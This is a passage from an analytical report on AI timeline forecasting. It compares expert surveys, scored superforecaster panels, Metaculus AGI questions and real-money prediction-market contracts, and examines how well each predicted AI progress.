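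More recent polls are quicker but much cruder. In the October 2026 Cybernews poll of 103 researchers, Playtech reports that 24.3% expected AGI within two years and another 19.4% within three to five. Including the 22.3% who thought it already existed, 66% expected AGI within five years at most, on a much looser definition than HLMI. Yet 52.4% said AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough, so at least 18% must believe that this breakthrough has already happened or will happen within five years.

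## Expert and superforecaster panels whose forecasts have been scored

The Forecasting Research Institute rewards accuracy, whereas people who answered the Cybernews poll or the AI Impacts surveys lose nothing if their dates prove wrong. For each question, the institute writes resolution criteria, the conditions that decide the answer, and scores the forecasts once the outcome is clear. It recruits experts and superforecasters, who earned that title with accurate predictions in earlier tournaments, mostly about near-term political events. Both groups expected too little progress on most of the AI questions with known outcomes. It is much harder to tell whether their AGI dates are also too late.

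### A tournament that closed a month before ChatGPT

In 2022 the institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 80 superforecasters and 89 experts answered questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. Over four months they forecast and debated in four stages, partly in teams. The institute rewarded accurate forecasts and written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate. Participants made their last changes on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

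By 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had an outcome. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probability each group had assigned to four results in AI:

| Result that occurred | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
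| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

If we treat these as yes-or-no questions, the average Brier score (lower is better) is 0.82 for the superforecasters and 0.58 for the experts. Answering 50% every time would score 0.25. The comparison is harsh because it includes only things that happened, but neither group expected the progress.

Across all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate. Experts did better on AI but worse on climate technology, where both groups were too optimistic. The median expert expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the median superforecaster expected 0.32 million. The actual amount was 0.01 million. So the AI experts may have done better partly because experts tend to expect a lot from their own field, which happened to be right for AI.

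The tournament's forecasts of AI's inputs were less accurate. In an analysis written with the institute, Hadshar entered them into Epoch AI's Direct Approach model, which compares a compute requirement with projected spending, chips and algorithms.

| | Epoch's inputs in 2023 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly growth in spending on the largest training run | 34% to 91% | 6% to 11% | 6% to 20% |
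| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | 1.6x to 4.5x | 1.2x to 1.6x | 1.4x to 1.7x |
| Model's median date for transformative AI | 2036 | 2065 | 2052 |
| Model's chance of transformative AI by 2070 | 76% | 53% | 65% |
| Group's own stated chance by 2070 | n/a | 3.75% | 16% |

The superforecasters' median forecast for the cost of the largest training run by the end of 2024 was $35 million, less than Epoch's estimate of $60 million for 2023. Spending takes 26 years to increase fifteenfold if it grows 11% a year, but a little over two years at the 3.5x a year that Epoch now estimates for training costs. Even Epoch's 2023 range was much too low for the years since, though both ranges also covered later decades, when growth may slow.

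The algorithm forecasts are easier to excuse. The question covered only image classification, so a forecaster could give a low number and still expect fast progress in language models.

Participants gave reasons for expecting spending to level off. One team thought costs had been stuck at around $10 million for years. Others expected a shortage of training text, or thought the end of low interest rates would force technology companies to cut spending. One forecaster suggested that researchers had been "showing off" and that companies would soon come to their senses. The arguments were sensible in October 2022, when Meta and Google were cutting costs, but they failed because ChatGPT gave companies a commercial reason to spend.

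Low forecasts of compute explain only part of the groups' late dates. With the superforecasters' inputs, the model gives a 53% chance of transformative AI by 2070, but the superforecasters themselves put the chance at 3.75%. Their question counted transformative AI as having arrived in the year that world GDP rises more than 15% above its previous peak. Many of them must have doubted that enough compute would produce a sufficiently capable AI system, or that such a system would cause that much growth.

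### Asking the same people every month

The institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) began in June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes 339 experts from computer science, economics, the AI industry and policy research. About 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public answer the same questions. Most of the superforecasters had ranked in the top 2% for accuracy in a yearly round of a forecasting tournament funded by American intelligence agencies.

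The institute sends out new questions every month, on a different subject each time, and plans to continue for at least three years. In spring 2026 it asked about AI timelines and then, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), about disasters caused by AI. The median expert spent 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys, and the median superforecaster spent 90 minutes.

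LEAP improves on one-off surveys of researchers by showing panellists the resolution criteria before they answer and basing part of their pay on a scoring rule like the Brier score. The institute can also return to the same people, so it can distinguish changes of mind from changes in who responded. AI Impacts could do this only once, with a small group. Sarma and colleagues add that asking questions repeatedly may show which experts respond best to new evidence.

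Neither feature does much to improve a forecast about 2050. The institute can't pay people this year for accuracy about an event decades away, so the incentive applies only to nearer questions. Non-response is also at least as serious a problem as in the AI Impacts surveys. The institute identified 1,640 candidates from industry and recruited 57 of them. Murphy and colleagues reweighted the answers to match the traits of everyone on their original list and found the same main results, but reweighting can't correct for differences in opinion that those traits don't predict.

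The panel's members disagree a great deal. Roughly half of the variation in experts' forecasts comes from differences between people, and the other half from each person's own uncertainty. But forecasts hardly differed between the four professional groups. The economists were no more sceptical than the computer scientists, and people in the industry were no more optimistic than either, although only 20 of the industry people worked at the five leading AI companies the institute listed.

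### What the 2050 median means

Between 20 April and 11 May 2026 the institute asked when AGI would arrive. Summaries of the result differ because they shorten the definition. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), AGI is a commercially available system that meets two conditions:

1. It does better than "the 90th percentile professional human employee in every primarily non-physical occupation", judged by 2025 performance in all sectors. It must do so on at least nine in ten of the non-physical tasks in that person's job that have economic value.
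2. It has "an inference cost no more than 5x the cost of equivalent human labor".

A footnote to the same article describes the target differently, as beating top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks.

The institute asked for the probability that, before 2100, more than half of LEAP's panellists will agree that such a system exists. The median expert and the median superforecaster both said 80%. The institute then asked when this would happen, assuming that it does. The experts' median was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The superforecasters' median was 2047.

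The experts' 2050 date assumes that AGI arrives at some point, which they give an 80% chance. Their 50% chance of arrival by 2050 on that assumption is therefore a 40% chance overall. The same multiplication gives 20% by 2039 and 60% by 2065, so their overall chance reaches 50% in about 2057. This date is approximate because the median answers to the two questions may come from different people, but comparing 2050 with another survey's unconditional median will make the panel look several years more optimistic than it is.

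This target is easier than HLMI in most respects. It leaves out physical work, allows the system to fail at a tenth of the tasks, and lets it cost five times as much as a person. It's harder in that the system must beat very good workers and be available to buy. Yet the AI Impacts respondents put HLMI in 2042, and they answered 16 months earlier. Someone arguing for either an early or a late date could therefore cite a large group of experts from the last two years.

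The institute also repeated a question from its first survey, about how AI's impact by 2040 will compare with that of past technologies. The scale runs up to 10, with credit cards at 7, electricity at 8 and agriculture at 9. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. These shifts are small for nine months of rapid progress. About 15% of participants raised their forecast by more than a point, 11% lowered theirs by more than a point, and the rest stayed within a point of their first answer.

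### When a share of votes looks like a probability

LEAP's first report contained a mistake that shows how easily a question's wording can change the headline result. The institute had described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI does years of research in days or weeks and outperforms any human software engineer. Murphy and colleagues wrote that the average expert gave a 23% chance that the world would most closely resemble this scenario.

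The pseudonymous blogger titotal, following up another reader's point, noticed that the institute had asked what percentage of LEAP panellists would choose each scenario in 2030, rather than asking for this probability. An answer of 23% is therefore a forecast of a vote share. Similarly, a forecast that a candidate will win 55% of the vote doesn't mean she has a 55% chance of winning.

Two people with very different beliefs can give nearly the same answer. Suppose one sees a 23% chance of rapid progress and expects all panellists to vote "rapid" if it happens and none to do so if it doesn't. Her expected vote share is 23%. Another sees only a 5% chance, but expects 90% of panellists to vote "rapid" if it happens and 20% to do so if it doesn't. His expected share is 0.05 × 90% + 0.95 × 20%, or 23.5%. The published figure doesn't show which of them is typical. Some panellists probably also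 misread the question, and at least one superforecaster said he had.

The institute corrected the report, which now states that the average expert thinks 23% of LEAP panellists will say the world most closely mirrors the rapid scenario. The team defended asking about a vote on the grounds that people may still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, whereas a vote can be scored. That is a fair reason, but the institute could also have asked for each person's own probability, as titotal suggested. The team also pointed out that the report's main findings rest on many other questions.

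The choice of scenarios may also have influenced the answers. Even in the slow scenario, AI can fully automate half of the freelance programming jobs that take people up to eight hours. Someone who expected less progress still had to choose "slow", and may have taken the label as a hint about what counts as normal progress.

The later AGI question also relies on a vote, but it asks for the chance that a majority agrees, so an answer of 80% is a probability. It is the probability that most panellists will say AGI exists, which can differ from the probability that it does. A panellist who is 90% sure that AGI will exist by 2100, and 89% sure that a majority would then recognise it, should answer 80%. The institute has promised only three years of surveys, so there may be no panel left to vote in 2050.

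### Forecasts against outcomes

In October 2026 Benjamin Todd, a writer and LEAP panellist, compared 18 months of progress with the forecasts of several groups, including his own. This table combines the figures from his review with figures published by the institute and by Murphy and colleagues.

| Measure | Forecast by group | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems) | Experts: 75% by 2030. Public: 50% by 2030. Todd: 32% by end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 94% by September 2026 |
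| LiveCodeBench Pro (hard programming problems) | Experts: 14% in 2026, 33% by end of 2030. Todd: 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
| Longest 80% time horizon by end of 2026 | Experts: 3.4 hours. Superforecasters: 3.5 hours. Public: 3 hours. Todd: 6 hours | 3 hours 6 minutes, published May 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters: $90 billion. Todd: $225 billion, for the leading AI companies | $100 billion by July 2026 |
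| Share of work done with AI, end of 2025 | Most forecasters: 4% | 5.7% |

The panellists' forecasts missed most clearly on FrontierMath. They gave these forecasts in summer 2025, and within about 14 months AI passed the level that the median expert had expected at the end of 2030. Only 23% of experts had expected a score of at least 90% by 2030.

The programming result looks just as bad but depends on very few problems. One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's report pointed out that the set had 15 hard problems when panellists answered. The four best models had each solved one. The experts' forecast of 14% for 2026 therefore meant about two problems, and GPT-5.2 soon solved five. Todd's figure of 53% would mean eight problems. The experts were plainly too cautious, but a difference of a few problems greatly changes how accurate a forecast looks.

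Forecasts of the time horizon came much closer, partly because panellists had a recent starting point of 1.5 hours and only had to look eight months ahead. METR published the 3-hour result for Claude Mythos Preview three days before the survey closed. The same panellists' longer-range forecasts already look doubtful. The median expert gave an even chance that AI would reach an 80% horizon of eight hours by 2030, the median superforecaster by 2028, and the median member of the public by 2037. Eight hours is fewer than one and a half doublings from 3 hours 6 minutes, which would take about five months if the horizon doubles every four months and about ten if it doubles every seven.

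Revenue is the one measure on which Todd may have been far too optimistic. At their third-quarter pace, OpenAI and Anthropic together would earn about $108 billion a year, less than half of his median forecast for the end of 2026.

The figure for work is weaker evidence than it seems. According to Murphy and colleagues, the survey gave panellists a figure of 2% for the share of American work hours that AI assisted in late 2024. That number came from an early version of a study whose later range has a midpoint of 4.1%. A panellist who forecast 4% for the end of 2025 was predicting that AI use would double. If the 5.7% comes from the newer method, AI use grew by about 40%. These panellists forecast too low a level because their starting point was wrong, and they may even have expected growth that was too fast.

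### Which groups came closest

Todd concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most and that experts did somewhat better. Company leaders were the only group he found too optimistic, and only slightly. He writes that someone who expected the leaders' six-month predictions to come true in six to 18 months would have done well.

That rule is generous to some of them. In December 2024 Elon Musk thought it increasingly likely that AI would surpass any single human's intelligence by the end of 2025, but by the panels' definitions it did not. The rule also gives a very wide range for AGI. In early 2025 company leaders expected it in two to five years, so if the true wait is one to three times as long, AGI arrives between 2027 and 2040.

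Todd chose which questions to review and took part in the contest he was judging. He discloses this and reports his own failures, including his forecast of a 7% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem by the end of 2027. He calls that forecast "woefully off" if OpenAI's claim about the Navier–Stokes equations holds. LEAP's experts did better on a similar question. In 2025, their median forecast was a 60% chance that AI would solve such a problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2040. A success in 2026 would fit that forecast reasonably well, though a quarter of the experts had put the chance below 30%.

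Todd gives two reasons for his errors. In early 2025 he couldn't tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would continue, so he often forecast progress halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also treated benchmark scores as if they rose in a straight line. At low scores, a rise from 2% to 4% represents about as much progress as one from 10% to 20%, so models can look nearly hopeless on a benchmark a year or two before they master it.

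People who followed AI closely predicted some 2025 benchmark results almost exactly, and guessed too low or too high on others. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reviews forecasts that 421 people made around the start of 2025 in a survey by the AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress. Half of them expected HLMI by 2030. Their median forecast for FrontierMath at the end of the year was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. They were also nearly exact on a set of machine-learning research problems. They guessed too low on computer use (60% against 72.6%) and cybersecurity (62% against 82%), and too high on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark (88% against 80.9%).

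But even this group, which was optimistic about benchmarks, was less accurate about what would happen outside the laboratory. It underestimated the combined annual revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI by almost half, forecasting $16 billion when they reached $30.4 billion. It also expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, when about 0.6% did.

### How much the misses prove

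The five failures in the table of LEAP forecasts are related. FrontierMath scores, LiveCodeBench Pro scores and the time horizon all rose because companies trained the same few models with more reinforcement learning, and the better models also brought in more revenue. A forecaster who underestimated that development would miss on most rows.

How badly the superforecasters missed in the 2022 tournament depends on whether its four AI results were related. If the results had been independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would imply a chance of about one in 32,000 that all four would happen, and we would have to conclude that their whole method was broken. If a single cause produced all four, that chance could be as high as 2.3%, the lowest of the four probabilities. That would still be a bad miss, but forecasters who answer hundreds of questions should expect a few like it.

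Eighteen months is also a short period. Progress may have been unusually fast during it, or unusually slow before it. The questions that resolve early tend to be about benchmarks, because benchmark questions are easy to write and quick to settle.

The same forecasters have been about right on the economy. Todd notes that most of them expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and he agrees there have been none. They don't deserve much credit for this, since "no change" is usually a safe forecast over 18 months, but it is evidence against the view that they underestimate everything about AI. Their growth expectations also remain modest. The survey of 69 economists discussed earlier also included AI specialists, superforecasters and members of the public. *How fast is AI going to develop?* reports that only the AI industry group expected economic growth above 4% a year even if AI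 progresses rapidly.

All of this makes it hard to say how far the experts' 2050 forecast should move. Suppose a panellist in 2025 expected a score of 75% on FrontierMath at the end of 2030 and AGI in 2050, about 20 years later. The score came at least four years early, but that alone doesn't determine how she should revise her AGI date. If she still thinks AGI will take 20 years from that point, her new date is 2046. If she decides that everything is moving about 4.6 times as fast as she expected, as progress on FrontierMath did, the 24 years from 2026 to 2050 shrink to about five, and her new date is 2031.

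How far a forecaster who chose 2050 should move her date depends on why she chose it. If she thought AI would take a long time to solve hard technical problems, she was wrong and should move it much earlier. If she thought AI would solve them soon but struggle for decades with reliability, unfamiliar situations or the last few occupations, the results since 2025 hardly affect her reasoning. Epoch AI points to a similar disagreement between Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, and Ege Erdil, who co-founded Mechanize and argues for timelines of several decades. They differ mainly over how much benchmarks reveal about HLMI. In the AI Digest survey, people who expected HLMI by 2030 forecast the benchmarks about as accurately as people who expected it later.

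Still, it seems right to move the forecasts somewhat earlier. Few of the 2050 forecasts can have rested entirely on doubts that benchmark results don't address, and the experts' forecast of 2030 for eight-hour tasks suggests that in spring 2026 many still expected slow progress on well-defined work. By then they had seen some of the surprises, but not the 94% score on FrontierMath.

### Whether skill at forecasting politics carries over

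Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions such as whether a government would fall within a year. A good method for such questions is to find out how often similar events have happened and adjust a little for the details. This method is biased toward the status quo, and it works because most things don't change much in a year.

That preference hurts accuracy when the quantity being forecast multiplies every year. In the 2022 tournament, some participants doubted that the past 44-fold gain in training efficiency would continue, because such rates usually fall back towards the average. The Forecasting Research Institute also compared all the participants with two simple formulas, one assuming no change and one extending the current trend. The typical individual beat neither. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the median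 still did not beat the trend line. The comparison shows that a strong record of forecasting politics added little here. It covers all 38 questions, including many about slow-moving quantities and unlikely events, so it doesn't show that a trend line is always best for AI.

80,000 Hours compares two groups of superforecasters who used the same definition of AGI. In 2022, 33 participants in the tournament gave a median 25% chance of AGI by 2048. In 2023 Samotsvety, a team with an exceptional forecasting record, gave about 28% by 2030, a similar chance for a date 18 years earlier. ChatGPT came out between the two forecasts. Samotsvety's members had also studied AI much more closely than the tournament participants, but they had chosen to study it because they thought it important.

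In LEAP's first surveys, superforecasters expected slightly less progress than experts did. By spring 2026, they gave earlier dates than the experts for AGI and for eight-hour tasks, and had raised their view of AI's impact by about twice as much. This fits the idea that superforecasters are good at revising their beliefs even when they start with little knowledge of a field, but it could also be that they simply started further behind.

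Ideally, we could find the people who forecast AI's next year best and ask them about the next 30. The institute tried something similar with the tournament, but found no relationship between people's accuracy on the 38 settled questions and their estimates of the risk of global catastrophe by 2100. LEAP will be a better test for AI timelines, because its short-term questions are nearly all about AI and the institute plans to repeat earlier questions from the second year onwards. If the panellists who were most accurate on FrontierMath and revenue also give much earlier dates for AGI than the others, that would be a reason to trust those dates more than the panel's median.

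## Metaculus, Kalshi and Polymarket

The Forecasting Research Institute chooses who joins its panel, but anyone can forecast on Metaculus or trade on Kalshi and Polymarket, and the results change from day to day. In late October 2026, the median date on Metaculus for the "first general AI system" was November 2030, about two decades before the LEAP experts' date for AGI. In April, it cost 44 cents on Kalshi to buy a contract that pays a dollar if OpenAI announces AGI before 2030. Both figures depend on the exact terms of the question. Metaculus requires, among other things, a robot that can build a model car, while Kalshi requires only an announcement from OpenAI.

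### Pooled forecasts and traded contracts

Metaculus users state probabilities and earn points, not money, for accuracy. On a question about a date, each user draws a probability curve over the possible dates. Metaculus combines everyone's latest forecasts, giving newer ones more weight, and reports the median of the combined curve. Under its published formula, the nth-oldest forecast has a weight proportional to e^√n. On a question with 1,800 forecasters, the newest 57 or so forecasts have half of the total weight, so a few dozen people can move the date within days of a new model's release.

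On a prediction market, people trade contracts instead. A "Yes" contract pays $1 if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't, so people usually read a price of 60 cents as a 60% chance (HR NEWS, *Betting on the Ballot*, 2026). At that price, a trader who believes the chance is 70% can expect to gain ten cents by buying Yes, and one who believes it is 50% can expect to gain the same by buying "No" for 40 cents. The price reflects the beliefs of whoever is willing to risk the most money, whereas Metaculus gives a newcomer's forecast from this morning more weight than an expert's from last year. Manifold runs similar markets with play money.

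### The "weakly general" question

In January 2020, a Metaculus user, Anthony (2020), opened the easier of the site's two main AGI questions, on when someone will devise, test and announce the first "weakly general" AI system. The original version, Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised*, sets four tasks that a typical college-educated person should find easy.

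| Requirement | Do current systems meet it? |
|---|---|
| Reliably pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize | Disputed |
| Score at least 90% on Winograd schemas | Almost certainly |
| Reach the 75th percentile on the SAT mathematics section from images of the pages, with fewer than ten SAT papers in the training data | The score yes; the limit on training data is hard to check |
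| Learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* and explore all 24 rooms within 100 hours of play | Specialised programs have explored the rooms, but with far more practice |

A Winograd schema is a sentence such as "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too big", where the reader has to work out what "it" means. GPT-4 scored 87.5% on a large set of such schemas in 2023, and its SAT mathematics score was well above the threshold. One system must do all four tasks and be integrated enough to explain its reasoning on an SAT problem or report its progress in the game, so a chatbot joined to a separate game-playing program wouldn't meet the criteria.

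In a Turing test, a judge talks in writing with a person and a machine and tries to tell them apart. Johnson, writing for the University of California, reports that judges in a San Diego study took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, more often than they chose the real humans. Those conversations lasted only five minutes. Judges in past Loebner contests asked trick questions, and *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) argues that this makes the test the hardest of the four, because it is the only one in which people try to make the machine fail.

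A commercial chatbot would probably fail the test however intelligent it was, because a judge could ask how to make a chemical weapon and recognise the polite refusal. A company could train a version that pretends to be a person, but it has little reason to, and nobody has held the Loebner contest since 2019. A "confident credible statement" from the developers that their system meets the criteria can also settle the question. If people disagree, the question's author and two AI experts of his choice decide by majority vote. Forecasters therefore have to predict how companies and judges will behave as well as how AI will progress.

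### The "general" question

The harder question opened in August 2020. Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question* reproduces the question's criteria, which at least some humans must be able to meet.

| Requirement | Do current systems meet it? |
|---|---|
| Pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test with text, images and audio | No accepted demonstration |
| Assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4, or something equivalent, from written instructions | No accepted demonstration |
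| Average at least 90% on MMLU, with at least 75% in every subject | The average yes; the minimum is less certain |
| Solve at least 90% of the interview-level problems in APPS, a set of programming exercises, at the first attempt | Very probably |

The robot is the most obvious obstacle. AI researchers were too optimistic about laundry folding, and a detailed model kit has many small parts that a robot must handle precisely. One successful demonstration is enough, but a laboratory that builds only software may never attempt it.

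The minimum MMLU score could also delay the date for reasons unrelated to intelligence. When researchers checked MMLU's answer key in 2024, they found errors in 57% of the virology questions they examined. A system that answered all of those questions correctly could still score below 75% in that subject. Developers now mostly report results on programming tests newer than APPS, so somebody may have to run APPS specially to check that requirement.

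AI could also meet all the criteria without being able to do most people's jobs. Apart from the model kit, the longest test lasts two hours, and none requires the system to manage a project for months. On Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, the price implied a 76% chance that the system that resolves the Metaculus question won't deserve to be called AGI, though only seven people had traded. Conversely, a system that could do all office work but couldn't control a robot would transform the economy without meeting the criteria.

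### Six years of medians

| Date of reading | Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| Early 2020 | 2050 | Not yet open |
| Second half of 2020 | 2032 | Probably about 2070 |
| October 2021 | 2047 | – |
| Spring 2022 | October 2042, then 2036 | Mid-2057 |
| Spring 2023 | January 2026 | October 2031 |
| February 2025 | – | April 2030 |
| July 2025 | May 2027 | – |
| August 2025 | April 2027 | – |
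| October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 |
| March 2026 | – | September 2032 |
| July 2026 | August 2028 | October 2032 |
| October 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 |

The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* is the main source for the weak question's early medians and the general question's 2022 and 2023 values. For the latest row, Metaculus also gives the range between the 25% and 75% points, which is September 2026 to November 2029 for weakly general AI and March 2028 to October 2036 for general AI.

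The 2020 figures seem to contradict each other because people quote different questions under the same name. Sarma and colleagues write that Metaculus users expected AGI in about 2070, while forum posts from the time give 2032. The 2032 date comes from the weak question, which was then called "first Artificial General Intelligence". The 2070 date most likely comes from the general question, because TechBullion (2026) repeats it next to a median of 2033 for early 2026, and only the general question had a median near 2033 then.

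Mixing the two questions exaggerates the change. The general question's date has moved about 40 years earlier since 2020. The weak question's date is 23 years earlier than its first median, which came from only about 20 forecasters, but less than five years earlier than the 2032 median later that year. Comparing 2070 from the general question with 2027 from the weak question gives a fall of 43 years, which did not occur on either question.

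The general median has also moved later for long periods. Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) showed a median of April 2030 in February 2025 and June 2033 by the end of October 2025. Even after the sharp fall of autumn 2026, the median was seven months later than in February 2025. It can also move a lot in a short time. Copies of the page kept by Longterm Wiki show it moving from April 2033 to September 2032 in 17 days in early 2026.

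### Why the easier target moved away

Between August 2025 and July 2026, the median for weakly general AI moved 16 months later, from April 2027 to August 2028. Forecasts by Kokotajlo and others moved earlier over much of the same period. Much of the difference comes from the passage of time. If someone thinks the event has the same chance of happening every month, their median stays the same distance ahead, so each month without a result moves the date a month later. This could account for 11 of the 16 months. The other five are the increase in the median wait, from 20 months to 25.

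The other five months are probably due to the test rather than the technology. Suppose a capable system already exists and the only uncertainty is whether anyone will run an acceptable test. If the chance of that is 35% a year, the median wait is 19 months. If forecasters lower the chance to 28%, perhaps because another year has passed without one, the median wait rises to 25 months, even though their views about AI haven't changed.

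The general question provides some evidence for this explanation. Between October 2025 and July 2026, its date moved eight months earlier, while the weak question's date moved ten months later. If users had lost confidence in AI progress, both dates should have moved later. But we can't rule out a change in who was forecasting, because so few people determine most of the result.

By late October, the date for weakly general AI had moved almost a year earlier, and the date for general AI about two years earlier. OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra in September. A new language model is a good reason to expect a system to pass the written tests sooner, but a weaker reason to expect one to assemble the model car two years sooner.

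The lower end of the October range for weakly general AI, 23 September 2026, was already in the past, so a quarter of the pooled probability was on dates that had gone by. This could be reasonable, because the official date is the day a successful system's abilities first become public, and judges may recognise a system months after its announcement. It could also mean that many users hadn't updated their forecasts. On the same page, the lower end for the launch of an Apollo-style government AGI project was July 2026, also in the past.

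### The record, and who made it

Metaculus's AGI questions have no official result, but some of their median dates have passed. In spring 2023, users gave weakly general AI an even chance of arriving by January 2026. Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* records another Metaculus median, of October 2025. Both dates were too early under the questions' rules. It is impossible to tell from this whether users overestimated the technology or just assumed that someone would run the tests.

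One check of the site's wider record, from about 2021, covers 259 AI questions. Questions become easy to forecast just before they settle, so the analyst used the community's forecast from a quarter of the way through each question's life.

| Type of question | Settled | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 41 | The forecasts implied about 17 Yes results; there were 11 |
| A quantity | 16 | Two results fell in the middle half of the forecast range, where about eight should have |
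| A date | 7 of 41 | Six came earlier than the median forecast |

The Brier score on the yes-or-no questions was 0.203, slightly better than the 0.25 for always answering 50%. If the questions were unrelated, the chance of 11 or fewer Yes results would be 2.5%, which suggests that users expected too much progress. The results of AI questions tend to be correlated, though, so the evidence is weaker than the 2.5% figure implies. Half of the questions also lasted less than 77 days, so they are a poor guide to forecasts for 2030.

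The forecast ranges on the quantity questions were much too narrow, but they showed no clear bias. Eight results showed faster or less safe progress than forecast, and eight showed slower or safer progress. The early results on the date questions are misleading, because a question about a distant event can settle early only if the event happens early. Of five events that users thought at least 75% likely to have happened by then, two had, and a third arguably had.

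Delays in settling questions also affected the record. One person who had written many overdue AI questions said he intended to settle up to 40 of them within weeks, but eighteen months later he had not done so. People will also have to settle the AGI questions, which are much harder to judge.

Metaculus is open to everyone, and its users choose which questions to answer. Readers can see that about 1,900 people have forecast the general question, but not how many understand AI well or have read the criteria. The weak median fell by six years in April 2022, after several impressive research papers, and the number of forecasters had grown from 284 to 354 in a month. Existing users may have changed their minds, or new users may have joined because they were already excited. Still, Metaculus users seem to have noticed something before most AI researchers did. Their median moved more than half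 a year before ChatGPT came out, while the results of the AI Impacts survey that summer had barely changed since 2016.

### The written criteria or a private idea of AGI

Users have argued for years about whether forecasters follow the criteria. Some find dates as early as 2027 unreasonable, because judges in the Turing test would recognize a safety-trained chatbot and because companies rarely disclose how many SAT papers are in their training data. Others reply that the tasks are short and mostly solved, so a forecaster could expect a system to complete them within a few years and still think that automating office work is decades away. Both arguments assume that forecasters have read the criteria, but other users doubt that all of them have.

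There is evidence that some forecasters read the resolution criteria carefully. Regular users learn to look for differences between a question's title and its criteria because that is how they earn points. On the Manifold market about 2025, one trader bet on No because of *Montezuma's Revenge* and the requirement for a unified system. The weak and general dates also moved in opposite directions in 2025 and 2026, which suggests that some forecasters distinguish between the two sets of rules.

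But the general date has often changed for reasons that seem unrelated to its hardest requirement. Between spring 2022 and spring 2023 it moved almost 26 years earlier, mostly because of language models. Better language models may help robots follow instructions, but few forecasters can have concluded from ChatGPT that a robot would build a Ferrari kit that much sooner. Many were probably forecasting human-level AI in a general sense, not the question's specific requirements.

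In another Metaculus question, the median forecast is that superintelligence will arrive 28 months after weak AGI. Adding that to the weak AGI median of September 2027 gives January 2030, ten months before the median for the supposedly less advanced "general" system. Adding medians gives only a rough estimate, and only 357 people answered the superintelligence question. The order could also make sense if a superintelligent system existed before anyone gave it a robot body. In that case, the general question would be a poor measure of AGI even if every forecaster had read it carefully.

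Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* copies the same criteria and had an expected date of about May 2036 in April 2026, more than three and a half years later than the Metaculus date at the time. The two dates aren't quite comparable because Manifold gives the average, which a few very late predictions can make much later, and the market had only 23 traders.

### What the AGI contracts pay for

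Real-money contracts avoid defining AGI by letting a company decide whether it has been achieved. Solflare's *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?* gives the rule for Kalshi's longest contract, which pays if "OpenAI announces that they have attained AGI by Dec 31, 2029". Kalshi also uses OpenAI as its source to verify the outcome. Polymarket has a similar contract on an announcement before 2027.

| Contract | January 2026 | By mid-March | April | June |
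|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kalshi, before 2027 | – | 16 cents | 15 cents | – |
| Kalshi, before 2028 | – | 28 cents | 26 cents | – |
| Kalshi, before 2030 | 40 cents | 48 cents | 44 cents | – |
| Polymarket, before 2027 | 9 cents | – | – | 12 cents |

The January prices are from TechBullion, the March ones from Octagon AI, and the June one from ClearMarket's *Will OpenAI announce it has achieved AGI before 2027?*. Taken as probabilities, Kalshi's April prices imply a 13% chance that OpenAI announces AGI in 2027 if it hasn't by the start of that year, and about the same chance in each of the next two years if it still hasn't. This steady rate looks more like uncertainty about when a company will make a statement than a forecast that AI will reach a particular level in a particular year.

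*Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'* (Revell, 2026) reported that Huang made this claim in September 2026, after OpenAI unveiled GPT-6 Astra. *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Claims AGI Has Arrived* (WBHP, 2026) noted that OpenAI had not confirmed it. Kalshi's rule requires an announcement from OpenAI, so the opinions of Huang and others outside the company don't count. Yes buyers win if OpenAI announces AGI, even on an easy definition. They lose if OpenAI builds AGI but declines to use the word for legal or political reasons, or if Google or Anthropic builds it first and OpenAI says nothing about its own systems.

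Polymarket's rules refer to a consensus of reporting but don't specify what happens if reports disagree. Disputes go to UMA, a system in which holders of a digital token vote on the answer, so traders also have to predict how those holders will judge the question.

### The cost of waiting

A contract that pays in several years is worth less than its probability suggests, because the buyer could have earned interest on the money. If p is the probability of Yes, i is the yearly interest rate and T is the number of years until payment, the two contracts are worth:

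Yes = p ÷ (1 + i)^T

No = (1 − p) ÷ (1 + i)^T

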